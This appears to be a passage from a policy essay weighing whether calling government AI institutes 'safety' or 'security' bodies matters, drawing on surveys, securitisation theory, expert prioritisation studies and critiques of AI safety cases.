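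Those scores make it harder to justify the halt as a precaution against misuse. Details of a working attack should stay secret, but a criminal can learn very little from a percentage in a table. If publishing scores were dangerous, it would be most dangerous for models like GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove.

The timing doesn't suggest that the name had much to do with the halt. The first renaming came a year earlier, and the institute published several reports in between. The models' growing ability to hack and a struggle over who should test them are a better explanation. The struggle also affected what outsiders could learn about the rules. After the non-profit Protect Democracy Project filed a freedom of information lawsuit, the administration agreed in September to a deal on documents about the voluntary testing framework. It later declined to produce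 key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

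## Does it matter which word is used?

Five arguments come up most often in the debate over whether the choice of word matters. Some say unclear terms lead governments to neglect work or do it twice. Others favour "security" because governments that distrust "safety" will still pay for it, while critics reply that using "security" narrows whose harms count and encourages secrecy. Ethics researchers point out that "safety" had already displaced "ethics" and "fairness". Sceptics think names are mostly presentation, and that duties and budgets decide what happens. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of changing only the word "safety" to "security", so the evidence for all five arguments is indirect.

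### Clear terms and neglected work

If one agency thinks "AI safety" includes attacks by hackers and another thinks it doesn't, each may leave the subject to the other, or both may fund the same research. Gekker and colleagues therefore want a standard taxonomy that explains how AI security relates to ideas such as safety, control and alignment.

They compared this proposal with many others. Researchers first interviewed five experts and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas, and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort involved, and the researchers counted the organisations' existing efforts on each subject. They combined the results in a formula:

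cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The extra 1 counts the new project, which would share the credit with any existing ones. The taxonomy ranked ninth on the published list of cost-effective projects but tenth of 68 by raw score, because the list leaves out an auditing project that scored higher. It wasn't among the ten most important projects, and its importance score of 15.2 was about a third of the score for the top one, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. The experts seem to have thought that agreeing on terms would be cheap and useful, but not urgent.

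These scores are less exact than they look. Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted a 5 into 100 points but a 4 into 10. A single top rating therefore contributes at least seven points to a project's average, which is nearly half of the taxonomy's score.

The evidence that unclear words cause neglect is also mixed. The National Science Foundation left defence against adversaries out of its programme on safe learning systems, but Qi and colleagues note that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a separate programme for that. The exclusion was also less dangerous than an unwritten one would be, because the Foundation had stated it openly and anyone could see what was missing.

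Unclear terms cause more obvious problems in law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework for frontier AI in which the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", a term the framework doesn't define. The institute compared another term, "critical safety incident", with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

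The best reply is that many disputes about words are really disputes about what governments should do. Qi and colleagues describe a panel on the scope of the US institute. Some speakers worried about expanding the definition of AI safety, while others thought the institute couldn't do its job without a broad one. A glossary wouldn't have settled this, because the speakers wanted the institute to do different things. Gekker and colleagues accept the point. They warn against standardising terms too early, and recommend recording genuine disagreements instead of trying to settle them with definitions.

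### "Security" as political protection

A Republican official may see "AI safety" as a Biden-era cause but still want to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. On this view, calling the work "security" lets the same scientists keep running much the same tests.

American politics in 2026 provides some evidence for this. More than 60 conservative allies of Trump, including Steve Bannon, urged him to require government testing and approval before companies release advanced AI, according to the OECD's *Trump Allies Urge Mandatory Government Testing for Advanced AI Systems* (2026). They cited risks to national security, jobs and critical infrastructure. Mandatory approval would go further than Biden's 2023 order, which only required companies to report.

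In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd also cites American leadership, stolen technology and attacks by foreign states as reasons for the US institute to resume publishing its reports. His letter never uses the word "safety", although he wants businesses to avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

But security arguments did not lead to mandatory testing. Trump's June order left testing voluntary, although "national security hawks", as the consultancy FGS Global (2026) calls them, had wanted more. The law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* cites a Politico report that a May draft provided for 90 days of voluntary review, three times the final limit.

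The protection also covers only some tests. A government that pays for tests only because they help national security has no reason to pay for tests of hiring software that marks down women. Both parties already supported tests for weapons and cyber attacks, so those tests probably needed the least protection.

### What surveys show about the two words

Politicians who distrust "safety" may be out of step with voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online in June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. It included separate questions about safety testing and national-security testing:

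| Voters | Support mandatory safety testing before release | Support federal national-security testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 59% | 12 points |
| Democrats | 72% | 56% | 16 points |
| Republicans | 72% | 65% | 7 points |

"Safety" did seven points better even among Republicans, though it should have done worse if the political-protection argument applied to voters. But the questions differed in more than one word. Respondents may have liked "mandatory" or "before release", or disliked "federal". The sample also had only about 339 Republicans, so the difference among them could be due to chance.

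The effects of "safety" and "security" are even harder to separate in other surveys. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% of 750 Republican voters supported testing advanced AI for "national security risks" before release. The question described this as a plan that Trump was considering, which probably raised support, and there was no equivalent question about safety. Gallup found 80% support for keeping rules on "AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly, but its question used both words.

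Two studies used experiments, but neither tested whether the choice of word matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between regulatory proposals whose features varied. Respondents preferred safety to innovation, governments to private bodies, and international rules to national ones. Because safety was compared with innovation, the results don't show how people would react to the word "security".

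The other study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that it matters a good deal which danger a message describes, but a campaigner could describe a threat to children as a matter of either safety or security.

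A proper experiment would be fairly easy to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one on a different wording question. Participants give their views on AI, read a packet that describes a system in either human-like or neutral language, and give their views again. Another group reads articles about severe risks from AI, to check that one reading session can change opinions at all. Researchers could use the same design to compare "safety" and "security". They would also need to test legislators or officials, because the political-protection argument is mainly about the people who set budgets.

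### Whose harms count, and who sees the results

The main academic theory about calling something a security matter is securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argued that an issue, however dangerous, becomes a security issue only when somebody, usually a government, presents it as an existential threat to something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, the government gains support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (the book, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

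The theory explains why critics care about the word. People can argue about the costs, rights and fairness involved in an ordinary policy problem, but when the problem is treated as a threat to the nation's survival, those arguments can look like obstruction. Harm to individuals, such as an applicant denied a job because of a biased program, may also seem unimportant.

By the 1998 definition, though, Britain's renaming was at most an attempt at securitisation, because Peter Kyle used strong language about losing control of AI but didn't ask for emergency powers. Later scholars broadened the theory to include routine measures, such as surveillance and classified paperwork, that can spread without a declared emergency. That version fits the United States better, because Trump's June order includes classified tests. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a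 Tech Policy Press article, objects that the main judgements about powerful models are now made inside the NSA, an agency built around secrecy, where outsiders can hardly contest them.

However, people can also use security to argue for openness, as Budd did. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that the US institute's refusal to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI put the country at greater risk.

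Security can also mean protecting more than the state. According to a House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026), the June order also directs agencies to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to cyber defences. That could protect a patient's records from hackers, but it wouldn't help a patient whom the hospital's own software treated unfairly, so the critics are right that a focus on security leaves out some harms.

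### Weaker standards under the name of "safety"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of AI Now argue that the way AI companies and AI safety organisations use the word "safety" threatens national security. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing the terms of safety engineering while dropping the standards behind them.

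In older industries, they argue, society decides how much risk is acceptable and engineers then measure whether a system stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed limiting nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers also set limits for particular equipment. The strictest level of one common scale allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

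AI companies use some engineering terms differently from engineers. An engineer's "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a specific setting. AI companies have applied the term to general models that might do almost any job, and have made unquantified claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe". A military official who sees a safety case might assume that the model meets military standards. The armed forces could then connect the model to a targeting system even though an enemy could tamper with the model.

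Khlaaf and Myers West argue that security and safety failures cause each other, so neglecting safety hazards would make defence systems less secure as well as less safe. For this reason, they don't want governments to put security ahead of safety. Restoring the British institute's old name wouldn't satisfy them, because they object to the kind of testing the institute does.

The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that tests of a model's capabilities serve a different purpose from safety certification. An aviation-style certificate can show that an aircraft is fit to fly, but not whether releasing a general model would help thousands of strangers commit cyber attacks. Khlaaf and Myers West also treated claims about dangerous capabilities as largely speculative, which is harder to defend now that models can complete a simulated attack on a company network. Their main demand still makes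 sense, though, because a hacking test can't show whether a model will identify military targets correctly.

### The older dispute between "safety" and "ethics"

Some researchers in AI ethics have a different reason not to regret the loss of the word "safety". In 2023 they objected that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from harms that were already happening. On this view, when the British institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025, it continued a change that had begun under its old name.

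People who worry about catastrophe reply that it might leave no chance to learn from the mistake, so governments have to prepare before there are any victims. Present harms still matter, but a small institute has to choose what to test first.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, describe the result as "a divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere". They argue that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude researchers with other reasons for making AI safe, give the public too narrow an idea of the field, and make people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures in general.

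JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris may be an example of that resistance. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things, including reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that traditional safety engineering is meant to make systems reliable.

To find out what AI safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They finished the search on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. The search found 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk.

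The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that makes a system unreliable. Other groups covered poor monitoring, badly specified goals and attacks by adversaries. The few papers directly about existential risk were in the smallest group, which covered undesirable behaviour. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering and should welcome people with many concerns, including existential risk.

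The review is good evidence that the field was broader than its public image, but its method probably exaggerates the difference. A search for "robust" finds many papers on making classifiers more accurate, written by people who may not think of themselves as AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the work on existential risk appears. They acknowledge both omissions.

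The review also doesn't fully answer the ethics researchers. Its search terms didn't include "fair", and its eight types of risk don't include discrimination. The field it describes easily includes engineers, but the recruitment program that marks down women still has no obvious place in it.

### Duties and budgets

Those who think the word doesn't matter can point to the US institute, which kept the same six tasks when it was renamed CAISSI. They can also point to the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, which would make the US institute evaluate models before release. But the institute couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The rule would be only as strong as the institute's capacity to finish its tests on time, so doubling the institute's staff would strengthen the rule more than replacing "security" with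 "safety" in its title.

This argument is strong for titles but weaker for definitions. The same analysis found that nobody could reliably enforce the framework's rules until it defined "severe risk". Officials also have to justify budgets in writing. If an institute's stated purpose is security, its director has to explain hiring somebody to study discrimination, but not hiring another hacking expert. The effect on any one decision may be small, but it could add up over the hundreds an institute makes.

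### Where the arguments really conflict

The first disagreement is over whether a name has any effect of its own. People who think "security" protects the work and people who think it narrows the work both assume the name has an effect. Sceptics think it mostly records a decision politicians have already made. The change to "super intelligence" could help settle this, but any effect on the US institute's hiring or research would take more than a few months to appear.

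People also disagree about values, which no experiment can settle. Unlike ethics researchers, some supporters of "security" would accept losing work on bias if that kept the tests for weapons and cyber attacks going.

Clear definitions can also conflict with political protection. A Republican who fears Chinese hackers and a Democrat who fears losing control of AI can both vote for a bill creating a "Center for AI Security" when nobody has defined "security". A precise definition might lose the bill one of those votes. Vague wording can therefore help create an institution, but it also makes it easier for a later minister to change what the institution does.

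Disagreements about secrecy don't depend on which word is used. Budd and Khanna wanted more to be published for the sake of security, while a safety researcher might want to withhold instructions for making a virus. Canada's AI Safety Institute favours being open about methods but keeping dangerous details secret, and an institute with "security" in its name could follow the same rule.
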